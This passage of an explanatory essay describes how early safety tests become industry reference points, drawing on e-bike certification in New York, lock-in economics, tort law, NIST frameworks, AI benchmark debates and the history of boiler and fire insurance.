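# How early safety evaluation standards become industry reference points in emerging technologies

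## What makes a safety evaluation an industry reference point?

A safety evaluation is a test or structured examination of a product, system or organisation that yields a result other people can use. Many evaluations matter only to the firm that ordered them and perhaps a few customers. A few come to matter to a whole industry. Buyers ask for them by name, insurers make cover depend on them, courts hear evidence about them and legislators write them into statutes. With a new technology, someone has to devise the first usable test before anyone has agreed what a good test would be, and that test may stay in use for a long time.

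Electric bicycles are a recent example. Under New York City's *Local Law No. 39 of 2023*, which took effect in September 2023, no shop may sell, lease or rent an e-bike unless an accredited laboratory has certified its electrical system to UL 2849. That standard comes from UL, formerly Underwriters Laboratories, a private American organisation. *Inspection Checklist Micromobility Devices And Batteries*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, lists certifying laboratories and the mark each puts on a device. Someone who buys a bicycle for delivery work has not read the test report or dealt with the laboratory, and looks for the mark instead, as the city's inspector does.

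### Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish a fixed vocabulary for the testing trade. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure. The result can be just a number. An audit goes further because the auditor collects information and judges how far the thing meets requirements that someone set before the audit. Testing and auditing are both forms of evaluation.

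Certification, which may follow, is a formal statement by a body independent of the maker that a product or process meets the requirements. ISO/IEC caution that such a statement gives no contractual or legal guarantee of its own. Any legal force it has comes from another source, which in the e-bike case is the city council.

Accreditation is formal recognition that a laboratory is competent and impartial and works consistently. The body that grants it may get its authority from a government, contracts or market acceptance. The New York law relies heavily on accreditation. It requires an "accredited testing laboratory", a term DCWP defined in a separate rule that refers to ISO. Several organisations are therefore behind the sticker on a bicycle frame. UL wrote the requirements, a laboratory (not necessarily UL's own) did the testing, an accreditation body confirmed the laboratory's competence,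 and the city made the process compulsory.

Who does the examining also matters. A first-party examiner is the maker itself or a consultant working on its behalf and under its control. A second-party examiner has a user's interest in the product. Purchasers are the obvious example, but ISO/IEC also count consumer organisations and regulators who enforce consumer-protection law. A third-party examiner is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product.

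Independence in this vocabulary means freedom from another organisation's control or authority. The definition does not mention money, so a laboratory that the maker chooses and pays can count as a third party as long as the maker does not control it. Such a laboratory is not necessarily impartial. ISO/IEC use impartiality as a separate term, which covers freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest.

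### Agreed standards and de facto ones

A standard is a published, agreed way of doing or judging something. The ISO/IEC definition, which the Croatian standards body HZN reproduces, requires consensus on the document and approval by a recognised body. ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010) describes how this works in practice. Industry, government, consumers or others must first show that a need exists and commit people to the work. A working group of experts then writes a draft. National committees settle their countries' positions and negotiate them in the ISO committee. ISO's member bodies, which numbered 159 at the time, then vote on the draft. ISO calls the result a double consensus, between market players and between countries.

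A de facto standard is a practice that most of an industry follows although no body has approved it and no law requires it. It can later become a formal standard. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, mention the PDF file format, which Adobe released in 1993 as its own design. Adobe didn't decide to hand it to ISO until 2007, and ISO completed the formal standard the following year. Similarly, from the late 1980s, computer and telecommunications companies formed closed groups to write specifications that would compete with those of their rivals. Some of these specifications became de facto international standards, and after a study in the mid-1990s, ISO and IEC set up a special procedure for accepting such documents. Because ISO has an interest in defending its own process as the better one, its acceptance of this rival route is fairly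 good evidence that the route works.

### Signs of a reference point

An evaluation is a reference point when people outside the tested firm use it to judge other firms. Anyone can check this by looking for the evaluation's name in supply contracts, insurance terms, court rulings, statutes, or what competitors publish about their own products.

A statute that names a test is a stronger sign than a competitor's citation, because a competitor can freely drop the test the next year, while the statute binds until somebody amends it. Even an open-ended statute favours the test it names. The New York law allows the city to accept other safety standards by rule, and DCWP has asked the public whether it should. Meanwhile the UL standards apply, and supporters of any alternative have to make the case for it. UL, whose standards the law names, applauded it on the day the mayor signed it (UL, 2023).

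The legal link can be tighter in Europe. Hurwitz and Lu point to Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act. Under that article, a high-risk system or general-purpose model that conforms to harmonised standards (those formally adopted for the purpose) is presumed to meet the requirements of the Act that those standards cover.

Use in American courts is a fairly weak sign that a safety evaluation has become an industry reference point. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported tort cases (suits over harm) about technology and found that compliance with a standard almost never decides a case, and that non-compliance alone rarely does. Judges mostly treat a standard as evidence and consider whether the jury should see it. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a crash involving the company's driver-assistance software, Tesla wanted to cite SAE J3016, which classifies driving automation by level, to show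 that its system requires a driver's constant supervision. The court admitted the document over the plaintiffs' objection, and the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million. J3016 doesn't test systems, so it is an imperfect example of a safety evaluation, but the case illustrates that a court can admit a standard as evidence without the standard protecting the company that cites it.

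An evaluation can be widely relied on and still be a bad guide, so these signs don't measure quality either. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji, Wallach and colleagues, 2025) finds static benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a score) in companies' deployment criteria and marketing, in procurement guidelines and in public policy debate. Such use already makes some benchmarks reference points. Yet the same paper holds that benchmarks poorly match the real-world performance and safety of deployed systems. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) similarly criticizes high-stakes decisions in government and business that rest on benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short-term tests.

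### The usual sequence

The path from a single test to a reference point commonly runs as follows:

1. Someone runs a one-off test to answer a particular question.
2. Others repeat it, and the procedure settles into a protocol.
3. Buyers or insurers start asking for the result.
4. Courts, regulators or legislators recognise it.
5. The test becomes routine, and firms plan for it as a cost of doing business.

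Hurwitz and Lu describe the later part of this path. In their account, competing designs come first, and formal standards are scarce because nobody yet agrees on the risks. Once practice stabilises, industry groups, insurers and regulators write it down as de facto standards. Those standards then become part of contracts, insurance requirements and regulations, which can take decades. American railways fit this pattern well. The Master Car Builders' Association developed technical standards for couplers, brakes and signalling, and federal law adopted them through the Safety Appliance Acts, beginning in 1893. Cars took longer. Manufacturers disputed for years whether seatbelts and airbags were practical, and federal safety standards are based on a 1966 statute.

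The pattern described here has exceptions. Hurwitz and Lu say in a footnote that their claim about timing reflects an intuition that future work might test. Their histories also cover only standards that succeeded, leaving out tests that the industry forgot after a couple of runs, so they cannot show how often a first test becomes a standard.

The order can also change. Cautious doctors saw Wilhelm Röntgen's X-rays, first used for medical diagnosis in 1895, as a curiosity. American courts began to admit X-ray photographs as evidence in 1897, and surgeons then took up the technique partly to protect themselves in case of a lawsuit. Legal recognition came before routine use and helped to cause it. With medicines, the Food and Drug Administration's own requirements for testing and labelling largely filled the role that trade associations had played for the railways. The e-bike law looks like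 a further variation. New York City reports outreach to more than 500 retailers about the new rules, and a list of laboratory logos to help shops and customers recognise certified devices. That effort suggests that many of them had not asked for certificates before, and that the law created some of the demand that would usually have come before it.

AI is the exception that Hurwitz and Lu care about most. Governments and standards bodies are writing formal standards for it before engineers have settled practices or courts have seen many accidents. In early 2026, Hurwitz and Lu found no mature body of insurers or certifiers for AI, and few AI standards that courts or regulators had taken up. They expect courts to use these early standards as evidence, but to be slow to treat them as defining reasonable care.

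### Abdu and Jacobs on the standards metaphor

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that people in other fields deliberate over a standard and then use evaluations to check whether products meet it, whereas in AI the evaluations come first and take the place of standards that nobody has agreed on.

The two accounts are compatible because they concern different things. The early AI standards that Hurwitz and Lu list include ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems, and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These cover how an organisation handles AI and its risks. Abdu and Jacobs write about tests of the models themselves, many of which come from the companies that sell the models. An industry can have plenty of management standards and very little agreement on how to test models. Much the same applies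 to the safety frameworks of frontier AI developers, the policies in which the companies building the most capable general-purpose models state what dangers they test for.

Abdu and Jacobs use NIST's definition of a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, which subject experts develop and a recognised professional organisation typically approves and publishes. They conclude that a standard is technical and rests on a consensus among people with relevant expertise, often backed by a recognised body. AI evaluations are plainly technical, but on consensus and expertise Abdu and Jacobs find ad hoc releases, often made in isolation and with little concern for conflicts of interest. They use the term "standards metaphor" for talk that treats such evaluations as if they were standards. This talk gives the evaluations a reputation for being neutral, stable, based on relevant expertise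 and equally effective for everyone.

On this argument, the confusion hides political choices about which harms a test covers, whose safety counts, and which languages and social groups are included. Because the output is a number, those choices look like engineering decisions. Authority also moves from regulators to test designers, and from specialists in consumer protection, civil rights or privacy to specialists in AI. New benchmarks keep appearing and nobody has settled which one suits which purpose, so a company can pick the test that makes its product look good.

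A laboratory can certify an e-bike to UL 2849 because the standard sets out requirements in advance. The comparison with AI fails here, because many AI benchmarks rank models without stating what any of them would have to achieve to be safe. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is testing without certification. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026), which is much more favorable to AI standards than Abdu and Jacobs are, lists five components of an effective AI standard: performance requirements, disclosure about data, transparent validation methods, protection against attack and an acceptable level of risk. Of these, a benchmark supplies only part of the transparent validation methods.

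Abdu and Jacobs offer uneven evidence for the metaphor itself. Their best example is the US Department of Commerce's decision in June 2025 to turn its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has standards in its name and evaluations at the centre of its work. They also quote Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was in its infancy compared with that for aeroplanes and cars, and that measurement needed funding. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for delaying regulation and putting industry expertise at the centre. That may be right, but Amodei also openly concedes that AI tests fall short of aviation's, so the passage is an odd example of borrowing aviation's authority. The essay interprets public statements and does not trace any law or ruling to an official who mistook an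 evaluation for a standard.

A private origin and a commercial motive do not set AI evaluations apart from earlier standards. Tests and standards have long developed together. In an early guide to terms, ISO (1976) already allowed a technical specification to contain test methods, and defined a standard as a specification that the affected interests had agreed to and a recognised body had approved. Abdu and Jacobs answer "Yes and no" to whether AI evaluations are like standards. They accept that companies have used standards as marketing, that industry has often had an outsized role in writing them, and that from around the 1980s small consortia of firms skipped the wider deliberation altogether. If anything sets AI evaluations apart, it is that people other than the author have examined and agreed to so few of them.

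They propose setting meaningful standards before evaluations, and using procedures that represent the public interest in both. They do not expect this to remove the politics, and they warn that making evaluations look more like standards could strengthen a false authority. Setting standards first is hard in a new field. Under ISO's 1976 definition, a standard must rest on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience, and people can only gain that experience by trying tests that no committee has yet approved. Public-interest procedures are easier to introduce, because a committee can take up a test that already exists, just as ISO took up the existing PDF format.

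It is doubtful that AI tests last long enough to become formal standards. PDF had been in use for about fifteen years when Adobe decided to submit it for standardization, and ISO then took more than a year to complete the standard. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) describes the standard responses to failing AI tests: when models max out a benchmark, build a better one, and when developers game an evaluation, tighten the protocol. Developers may move on from a benchmark before a standards committee can vote on it.

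## Why does the first workable test tend to last?

Many early tests disappear before any committee can vote on them. Others stay in use for decades, even though later tests can learn from their mistakes. Economists explain this by the benefits people get from using what others use, and sociologists by organisations imitating one another. Law adds further reasons, some of them strong. None of these explanations requires the first test to be the best available, though it may be, and economists have argued for about forty years over how to tell.

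### Increasing returns

A safety test is more useful to a firm when other firms use it too. A buyer who has read many reports from one test knows how to interpret the next one. Laboratories that run the test every week own the equipment and work quickly, and insurers can compare past results with past claims. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption, meaning that an option becomes more valuable as more people choose it.

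In a hypothetical example, test A has a quality of 5, and test B, devised later, has a quality of 7. Each firm already using a test makes it worth 1 more to the next firm. The next firm's choice therefore depends on how many users A gained before B existed.

| Firms already using A | Value of A to the next firm | Value of B, with no users yet | Next firm picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 | B |
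| 1 | 6 | 7 | B |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | either |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 10 | 15 | 7 | A |

Once A has three users, the next firm chooses A, which makes A worth 9 to the firm after it, and no firm adopts B. Each firm chooses sensibly, but all ten end up with 14 points each, when they would each get 16 (7 for quality and 9 for the other users) if they all used B.

A single firm cannot fix this. If it alone switched to B, it would drop from 14 to 7. Firms would gain from switching only if at least nine of the ten did so together.

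Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, worked out a more general case in which adopters disagree about which technology is better. Half initially prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each chooses the technology that is worth more to it at that moment. While neither technology leads by much, every adopter follows its own preference, so the lead rises and falls at random.

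The wandering stops when one technology gets far enough ahead. When neither has users, an adopter who prefers B values A at *a* and B at a larger amount, *b*. Each existing user of the chosen technology adds *s* to its value. This adopter switches to A once A's lead in users exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*s*. With the invented numbers, that is (7 − 5)/1, or 2, so a lead of three is enough. Both groups then choose A, and its lead only grows. A large enough lead for B likewise makes both groups choose B. Someone who knew every adopter's preferences but not their order of arrival could not predict which technology would win.

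This is lock-in, where a standard persists because others use it, even if a better one exists. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the work, concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily shift it. Timing matters so much because the subsidy needed grows quickly as more firms adopt A, as the invented numbers show. With three users of A, a sponsor of B would have to pay the next firm a little over 1 and the one after it a token sum, and later firms would then choose B without payment. With ten users of A, the sponsor would have to pay successive new firms more than 8, then 7, then 6 and so on, about 36 in all.

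Lock-in does not always happen. Arthur points out that if the gains from extra users level off, two technologies can share a market. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine did so until the 1920s, because one was more efficient and the other could handle a wider range of cotton. Two safety tests could coexist in the same way if each suited a different hazard. Arthur also thinks that in the most common real case, people adopt a technology for good reasons rather than by chance, and by the time conditions change, too many users and too much equipment depend on it to replace it easily. That probably describes safety tests better than an explanation based on chance, since the first test often has no competitor when firms adopt it.

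The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to stop the type bars from jamming. Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned perhaps 5,000 machines with this layout. Rival designs without type bars did not have the jamming problem, and some had a home row of ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words. Nevertheless, by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

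David attributes this to touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and which its inventors adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. As more typists learned a layout, machines that used it became more valuable to employers, and as employers bought those machines, more typists had reason to learn the layout. The overall cost of using a layout fell as more people adopted it. Retraining typists was expensive, but manufacturers could rearrange their keys cheaply, so they switched to the layout typists already knew.

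In product testing, too, a maker can usually switch laboratories fairly easily, but changing the people and paperwork around the test is harder. With e-bikes in New York, inspectors and shopkeepers already know the certification marks, and laboratories have bought equipment for UL's procedures. A maker with a better test report would first have to teach all of them to read it. In this respect a test is more like a railway gauge than a typewriter. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* uses gauges to illustrate how a technique, like a product, can gain from a network of users, since a railway benefits more from a gauge when more of its connecting lines share it.

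Expectations can speed this up or reverse it. David suggests that a system might win merely because buyers expect it to. Suppose three of ten firms use A and the fourth is choosing. If it expects the remaining six to choose B, B is worth 13 to it and A only 8. A credible announcement from a regulator or a large customer could therefore change the firm's choice without a subsidy.

The analogy fails for AI benchmarks because it assumes that A's quality stays at 5. Once every new model gets close to full marks on a benchmark, the score no longer helps a buyer choose, however many other people use it. Keyboards don't lose their usefulness in this way. If anything in AI testing is prone to lock-in, it is more likely to be the surrounding arrangements, such as the format developers use to report results or the organisations they turn to, than a particular set of questions.

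### Imitation under uncertainty

The arithmetic assumes that firms know what each test is worth, but with a new technology they usually can't yet know that one test deserves a 5 and the other a 7. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) offer an explanation that does not require this knowledge. They argue that organisations now become similar more because of pressure from the state and the professions than because of market competition. Once a set of organisations has formed a recognisable field, its managers make them more alike even while rationally trying to change them. DiMaggio and Powell call this isomorphism and attribute it to coercive, mimetic and normative processes.

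Coercive isomorphism is the process by which firms become alike under pressure from organisations they depend on, such as a government or a dominant customer. The more firms rely on the same source of money or permission, the more alike they should become. Suppliers to one large buyer should therefore all adopt that buyer's safety test, while similar firms with other customers need not. The suppliers should also drop the test fairly soon after the buyer does. The e-bike certificates that New York requires are a clear example of coercion.

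When managers do not know which methods produce which results, or their goals are vague, they model their organisation on others that seem successful. This is called mimetic isomorphism. If it applies to safety tests, a test should spread from the most admired firm, and firms should copy it most when they have the least evidence about it. This favours whichever test came first, since for a time it is the only one to copy. The first test would have this advantage even if firms gained nothing from using the same test as others.

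The normative form works through the professions. People who train in the same way, meet in the same associations and move between the same employers bring a shared idea of proper practice to each job. Organizations should therefore become more alike as their field becomes more professional. A test established this way should last as long as teachers and professional bodies pass it on, and a new syllabus should do more to displace it than a cheaper rival.

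In DiMaggio and Powell's account, a practice can spread this way without making an organisation more efficient. A firm that conforms may well prosper, but only because customers, officials and recruits reward what they recognise. Good evidence should therefore have different effects under imitation and under increasing returns. Publishing the 5 and the 7 should move firms to B if they were copying only for want of anything better, but publication alone will not move them if they benefit from one another's use of A.

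*The Iron Cage Revisited* sets out hypotheses but does not test them, and real cases rarely fit just one form. For example, according to Choi, in *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (2025), Microsoft led the effort behind NIST's Secure Software Development Framework in order to head off more rigid alternatives. The framework resembles Microsoft's own procedure for writing secure software, so without knowing Microsoft's role, a reader could conclude that officials had copied an admired firm. Microsoft's security practices have also drawn repeated criticism after serious incidents.

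### Industry custom in court

Lawsuits give a firm another reason to do what its competitors do. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. A defendant can cite its compliance with industry custom as evidence that it did, and a plaintiff can use any departure from custom to argue the opposite. A cautious company lawyer will therefore recommend the test that everyone else uses, largely regardless of what engineers think of it.

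American law limits this protection. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), named after one of two tugs that were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast from Virginia in March 1928 when each lost a barge in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their masters missed weather reports that would have led them to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time, but Judge Learned Hand, writing for a federal appeals court, still held the tugs' owner liable. He reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt an available device, and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

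Since *The T.J. Hooper*, courts have treated industry custom as evidence of due care, but custom does not define it. This weakens lock-in somewhat. A firm that uses test A because everyone else does risks liability if test B is available, inexpensive and would have caught the defect. Even a test that hardly anyone has adopted carries some legal weight, since a plaintiff can ask why the defendant did not use it. In practice, custom still has considerable influence, and in employment law judges have even deferred to compliance structures that firms designed for themselves.

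A plaintiff who relied on *The T.J. Hooper* in an AI case would find it much harder to prove causation than the coal owners did. Everyone agreed on what a radio receiver did, and other tugs had heard the forecasts and put into port. The AI plaintiff would have to show that a particular evaluation would have revealed a particular danger and that the developer would then have acted differently.

### Private standards in statutes and regulations

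Legislators can entrench a test far more firmly than custom does. Through incorporation by reference, a statute or regulation makes a document published elsewhere binding without reprinting it. New York's e-bike law does this with UL 2849. Lawmakers can then leave the writing of hundreds of technical clauses to engineers who know the subject.

Federal agencies in the United States have less choice over standards than a city council does. As Choi recounts, Congress in 1995 required them to rely on voluntary consensus standards, which private bodies write, instead of government-written ones. An agency may still write its own if no consensus standard exists, or if the existing one would be impractical or conflict with the law, but it has to document the need, which it doesn't have to do if it adopts the private standard. The first consensus standard to be published therefore has a good chance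 of ending up in the regulations.

Replacement is also slow because a federal regulation that incorporates a private body's standard adopts only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register approved. If the private body issues a better edition, the old one remains the law until the agency amends its rule. Writing the new edition takes time too. NIST once estimated that a new computing standard took an average of three years to develop in-house and five years with an outside industry group. A legislature can avoid the wait for an amendment by requiring whichever edition is current, but this gives a private committee power over the future content of the law.

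The European Union ties standards to law more loosely. Its product laws set general requirements, and European standards bodies write the technical detail at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, products that follow the standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements unless someone shows that they don't. Article 40 of the AI Act includes this presumption of conformity.

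Following a harmonised standard remains voluntary, but a firm that uses another method must show that it meets the law's general requirements, and an authority may disagree. Even a firm with a better test may therefore prefer the standard. With the invented numbers, the presumption adds a bonus to test A that does not depend on other users. A bonus of 3 would make A worth 8, against 7 for the other test, before any firm had tried either.

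The European method gives regulators more freedom to change the test than a statute that names one, because a committee can replace the standard without changing the law's general requirements. It still favours the first standard, because only that standard carries the presumption of conformity until a second appears in the *Official Journal*.

### Safe harbours and Choi's objection

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a firm from some liability if it follows a named standard. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 was the first American law to offer one for data breaches. A business sued by customers after a breach has a defence if it created, maintains and complies with a written security programme that "reasonably conforms to an industry recognized cybersecurity framework". The act lists six frameworks, and the first three come from NIST, including its Cybersecurity Framework, a general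 guide to managing the risk of computer attacks. When a framework's publisher revises it, businesses have a year to adjust their programmes, so the act does not tie them to one edition as federal incorporation does.

An Ohio firm choosing a framework now has a strong reason to choose one on the list. Commentators have also treated the act as a model for broader rules, in which following NIST's documents would count as taking reasonable care. Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, thinks the documents cannot support this use.

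His objection is that a legal standard has to separate firms that took care from firms that did not, and the documents give courts little basis for doing so. The Cybersecurity Framework has no minimum requirement. Its four tiers of readiness (partial, risk informed, repeatable and adaptive) reflect how formal a firm's policies are, and it encourages a firm to move up only where the benefits justify the costs. Two firms that both call themselves Tier 1 may have nothing measurable in common, and a tier number does not indicate how likely a break-in is. Firms set many of the key values in their own security controls, and the framework includes no performance metrics that a court could use to compare firms.

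As a result, any organisation can claim to have adopted the framework without changing what it does. Choi writes that adoption usually means only that a firm has produced documents to justify its existing practice. NIST regards the framework as a planning document and resists the idea that anyone can be "compliant" with it. Choi also doubts that ignoring the framework should count as carelessness, because he finds no clear evidence that firms that don't use it fare worse.

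NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is similar. It is a voluntary guide for organisations to govern, map, measure and manage their risks, but it leaves the choice of metrics and acceptable thresholds to human judgement. NIST deferred evaluating how well it works. Choi is more hopeful about the benchmarks, test methods and auditing tools that NIST has said it wants to develop for AI. He thinks they could bring real standardisation if NIST completes them.

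The first standard does not always last, as the history of NIST's earlier, stricter documents shows. After a 1965 law instructed it to develop uniform federal computing standards, NIST spent years working on the programming language COBOL, expecting it to dominate, but programmers and buyers preferred newer languages such as C. NIST has since withdrawn nearly all of its federal computing standards, and the Orange Book, the Defense Department's early criteria for judging secure computers, did not last either. In an earlier version of his article, Choi (2024) finds that NIST still maintains such standards mainly for data encryption, and credits their narrow scope. A laboratory can check whether software encrypts data in the prescribed way. Good software development is much harder to define, and the federal standards for it ended up requiring paperwork to defend decisions that each project had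 already made.

Choi considers several reasons why NIST retreated to flexible frameworks. Officials may have wanted to encourage innovation, or industry may have overstated the technical obstacles to avoid regulation. He gives most weight to experts' lack of agreement about which software practices work, which no agency can fix by decree. He plays down the influence of private companies, which is hard to reconcile with his own account of Microsoft's part in the software development framework. Experts do disagree, but some of those involved in the disagreement also had money at stake.

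If Choi is right, the Cybersecurity Framework lasts for a reason that neither Arthur nor DiMaggio and Powell describe. Businesses like it largely because it is flexible. Few can fail it, so few have a reason to stop using it or to pay for a replacement, and a safe harbour gives them a further reason to keep using it. Some businesses would fail a stricter evaluation, and they would look for another one.

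### Lock-in or merit

The case for lock-in so far rests on models, hypotheses and the example of the typewriter. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis accept that early choices shape later ones, but deny that this shows markets get stuck with the wrong product. They also criticize writers on the subject for conflating separate claims.

Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate the difference with the contest between the VHS and Beta formats for home video. If the two were equally good, users still needed a common format, so VHS's victory was partly an accident but did no harm. If Beta later turned out to be better in ways no one could have foreseen, people might regret choosing VHS, but nobody made an avoidable mistake. The market failure that interests Liebowitz and Margolis, which they call third-degree path dependence, occurs only if people had the information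 to see that another choice was better, could feasibly have made it, and did not. They argue that this is very hard to establish in theory or in fact. They also reject the claim that Beta was better.

On this view, the cost of switching counts too. The firms that took up test A before B existed made no mistake. If all ten moved to B, each would gain 2 points. If retraining staff and rewriting contracts costs a firm more than that, staying with A is correct even though B is the better test. If it costs less, the owner of B could pay firms to switch early, or a trade association could arrange for everyone to move on the same day. Arthur's model rules out such moves by assuming that no one owns a technology or can set its price, but Liebowitz and Margolis expect people in real markets to find them.

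The typewriter keyboard has not held up well as proof of a costly mistake. David cites wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days of their return to work. He explains that ordinary employers would not pay for a skill their typists could take to another firm, but few typists leave within ten days. It seems more likely that the Navy's figure was too optimistic than that employers everywhere overlooked an easy profit.

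Later research points in a similar direction. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) used probability theory and electronic search experiments to examine the origins of QWERTY, and found strong support for the view that particular historical circumstances shaped it. *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) concluded that the layout and its foreign relatives, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. These findings are compatible, because a solution that people adopt for historical reasons can still be a good one.

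Laboratory evidence also favours the sceptics. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes an experiment published in 2009 by the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who studied how likely market participants are to stay with an inferior product. They found no case of participants doing so and concluded that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

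This scepticism deserves less weight for safety tests than for keyboards, for two reasons. First, Liebowitz and Margolis rely on people who suffer from a bad choice and can gain by correcting it. A typist feels the effects of a bad keyboard, but a weak battery test can harm neighbours in the same building who had no part in choosing it, and the manufacturer may save money by keeping it. Second, a firm cannot pursue a profit opportunity if the law forbids it, as New York's law does with e-bikes that have passed only a rival test. Legal lock-in is therefore more plausible than market lock-in, and the experiments on markets have little bearing on it.

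To show that a test has lasted because of lock-in rather than merit, one needs evidence that a better test exists, that firms know of it, and that the gain from switching would exceed the cost, including the cost to laboratories and buyers. Researchers can compare keyboards by timing typists, and safety tests by looking at accident rates among products that passed each test. They can also run both tests on the same set of products with known defects and count how many defects each test finds.

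Newcomers' choices also help distinguish merit from lock-in, because a country or industry with no laboratories, trained inspectors or contracts tied to test A can choose more freely. Merit is the likelier explanation if newcomers study the alternatives and still choose A for reasons other than having their results accepted abroad, and lock-in is likelier if they choose B while established users stay with A. Galbraith and Kay (2025) list, among the conditions for path dependence, that the starting circumstances still matter within the system after a very long time. One can check this by observing what happens when a circumstance changes, for instance when a legislature deletes a test's name from a statute or a dominant buyer starts to accept alternatives. If firms then stay with the test voluntarily, that is some evidence in its favour, although they may be staying only because it is easy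 to pass.

There is little of this evidence for AI so far. Developers replace models so often that the models in a comparison of accident rates would be off the market before it was finished. Planting known defects in models and counting how many each evaluation finds is more practical because it does not require waiting for harm. New York's e-bike rules may provide a trial in an ordinary market sooner. If the city accepts other standards alongside UL's, manufacturers will be able to choose between them. Their choices will help show how much UL 2849 depends on being written into the law, although laboratories will already have paid for their UL equipment.

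## How did insurers make product safety testing routine?

UL, whose standard New York applies to e-bikes, began in the 1890s as a laboratory for fire insurers. By then, boiler insurers had been selling inspection and insurance together for more than thirty years.

### Steam boilers

A steam boiler can burst if a plate cracks or a safety valve sticks. Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* puts American boiler explosions in the 1850s at almost one every four days. In 1865 the river steamer *Sultana* exploded, killing more than 1,800 people. Many owners saw such disasters as acts of God.

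Boiler inspection came before boiler insurance. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an actuarial paper from about 1916, traces both to England. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, steam users formed an association in Manchester to inspect boilers, but it paid nothing if one blew up. In 1859 another English company offered insurance along with inspection. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination to the United States in 1866. According to Munich Re, which now owns the company, its founders reasoned that inspection would make boilers safer, while insurance would give owners a reason to accept inspection and would guarantee its quality.

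The founders had few past claims to work from, and Fitch thinks they set prices largely by judgement. They charged 1 to 1.5 per cent of the sum insured each year, so a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover might pay $40. By Fitch's time, about half of premium income went on inspection.

A hypothetical example shows why an insurer would spend half of a premium on inspection. Suppose a plant insured for $4,000, at a premium of $40 a year, has a 1 in 100 chance of a total loss each year. The insurer would pay out an average of $40 a year, which is the whole premium. If a $20 inspection cuts the chance to 1 in 400, the expected claim falls to $10, and the insurer has $10 left for its other costs. Because the insurer bears the loss, it gains from a truthful test, and an inspector who passed a cracked boiler to please its owner would cost his employer money.

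That incentive applies only to losses the policy covers. The first Hartford policies paid fixed sums for boilers, machinery and buildings, and insurers later added liability for deaths and injuries. An owner could also avoid the inspector by not buying insurance.

In January 1871, the company's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous, according to a magazine report reprinted in HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023). Munich Re's *If it were just insurance, it wouldn’t be HSB* claims that "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, making and maintaining boilers. If so, they were a de facto standard long before states wrote general construction rules, but this is the company's own account of its influence.

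In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and the building caught fire. Fitch counts 175 people injured, of whom 58 died, and about $250,000 in property damage. Massachusetts then created a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907 and regulated how makers built boilers as well as how owners ran them. Ohio adopted similar rules in 1911.

Boiler makers who sold across state lines now faced the prospect of different rules in each state. In 1911, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write a uniform code, and in 1915 the society published the first version, the 1914 edition. States adopted the code one by one over the following decades, often by reference. This gave a private society considerable power over manufacturers, which the Supreme Court later considered in *ASME v. Hydrolevel*.

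### Merrill's laboratory

Fire insurers worried about electricity before they had much experience of it. In 1892 the companies due to insure the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago considered refusing. Miles of wiring ran close to walls of jute and plaster, in a city that had burned in 1871. Two local insurers' associations sent for William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who inspected wiring for insurers in Boston. His Boston employers had already turned down his proposal to test electrical equipment before it went on sale.

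Merrill followed the fire patrols around the fair site and reviewed the wiring and exhibits. According to *Engineering Progress* (2016), the authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, the insurers then wrote the policies at least partly because of his inspections. After the fair, Merrill opened a laboratory above a fire insurance patrol station with $350 of equipment. *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, a company history, names the Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association as the laboratory's funders. *Engineering Progress* adds some electrical manufacturers, so insurers were not the only funders, even at the start.

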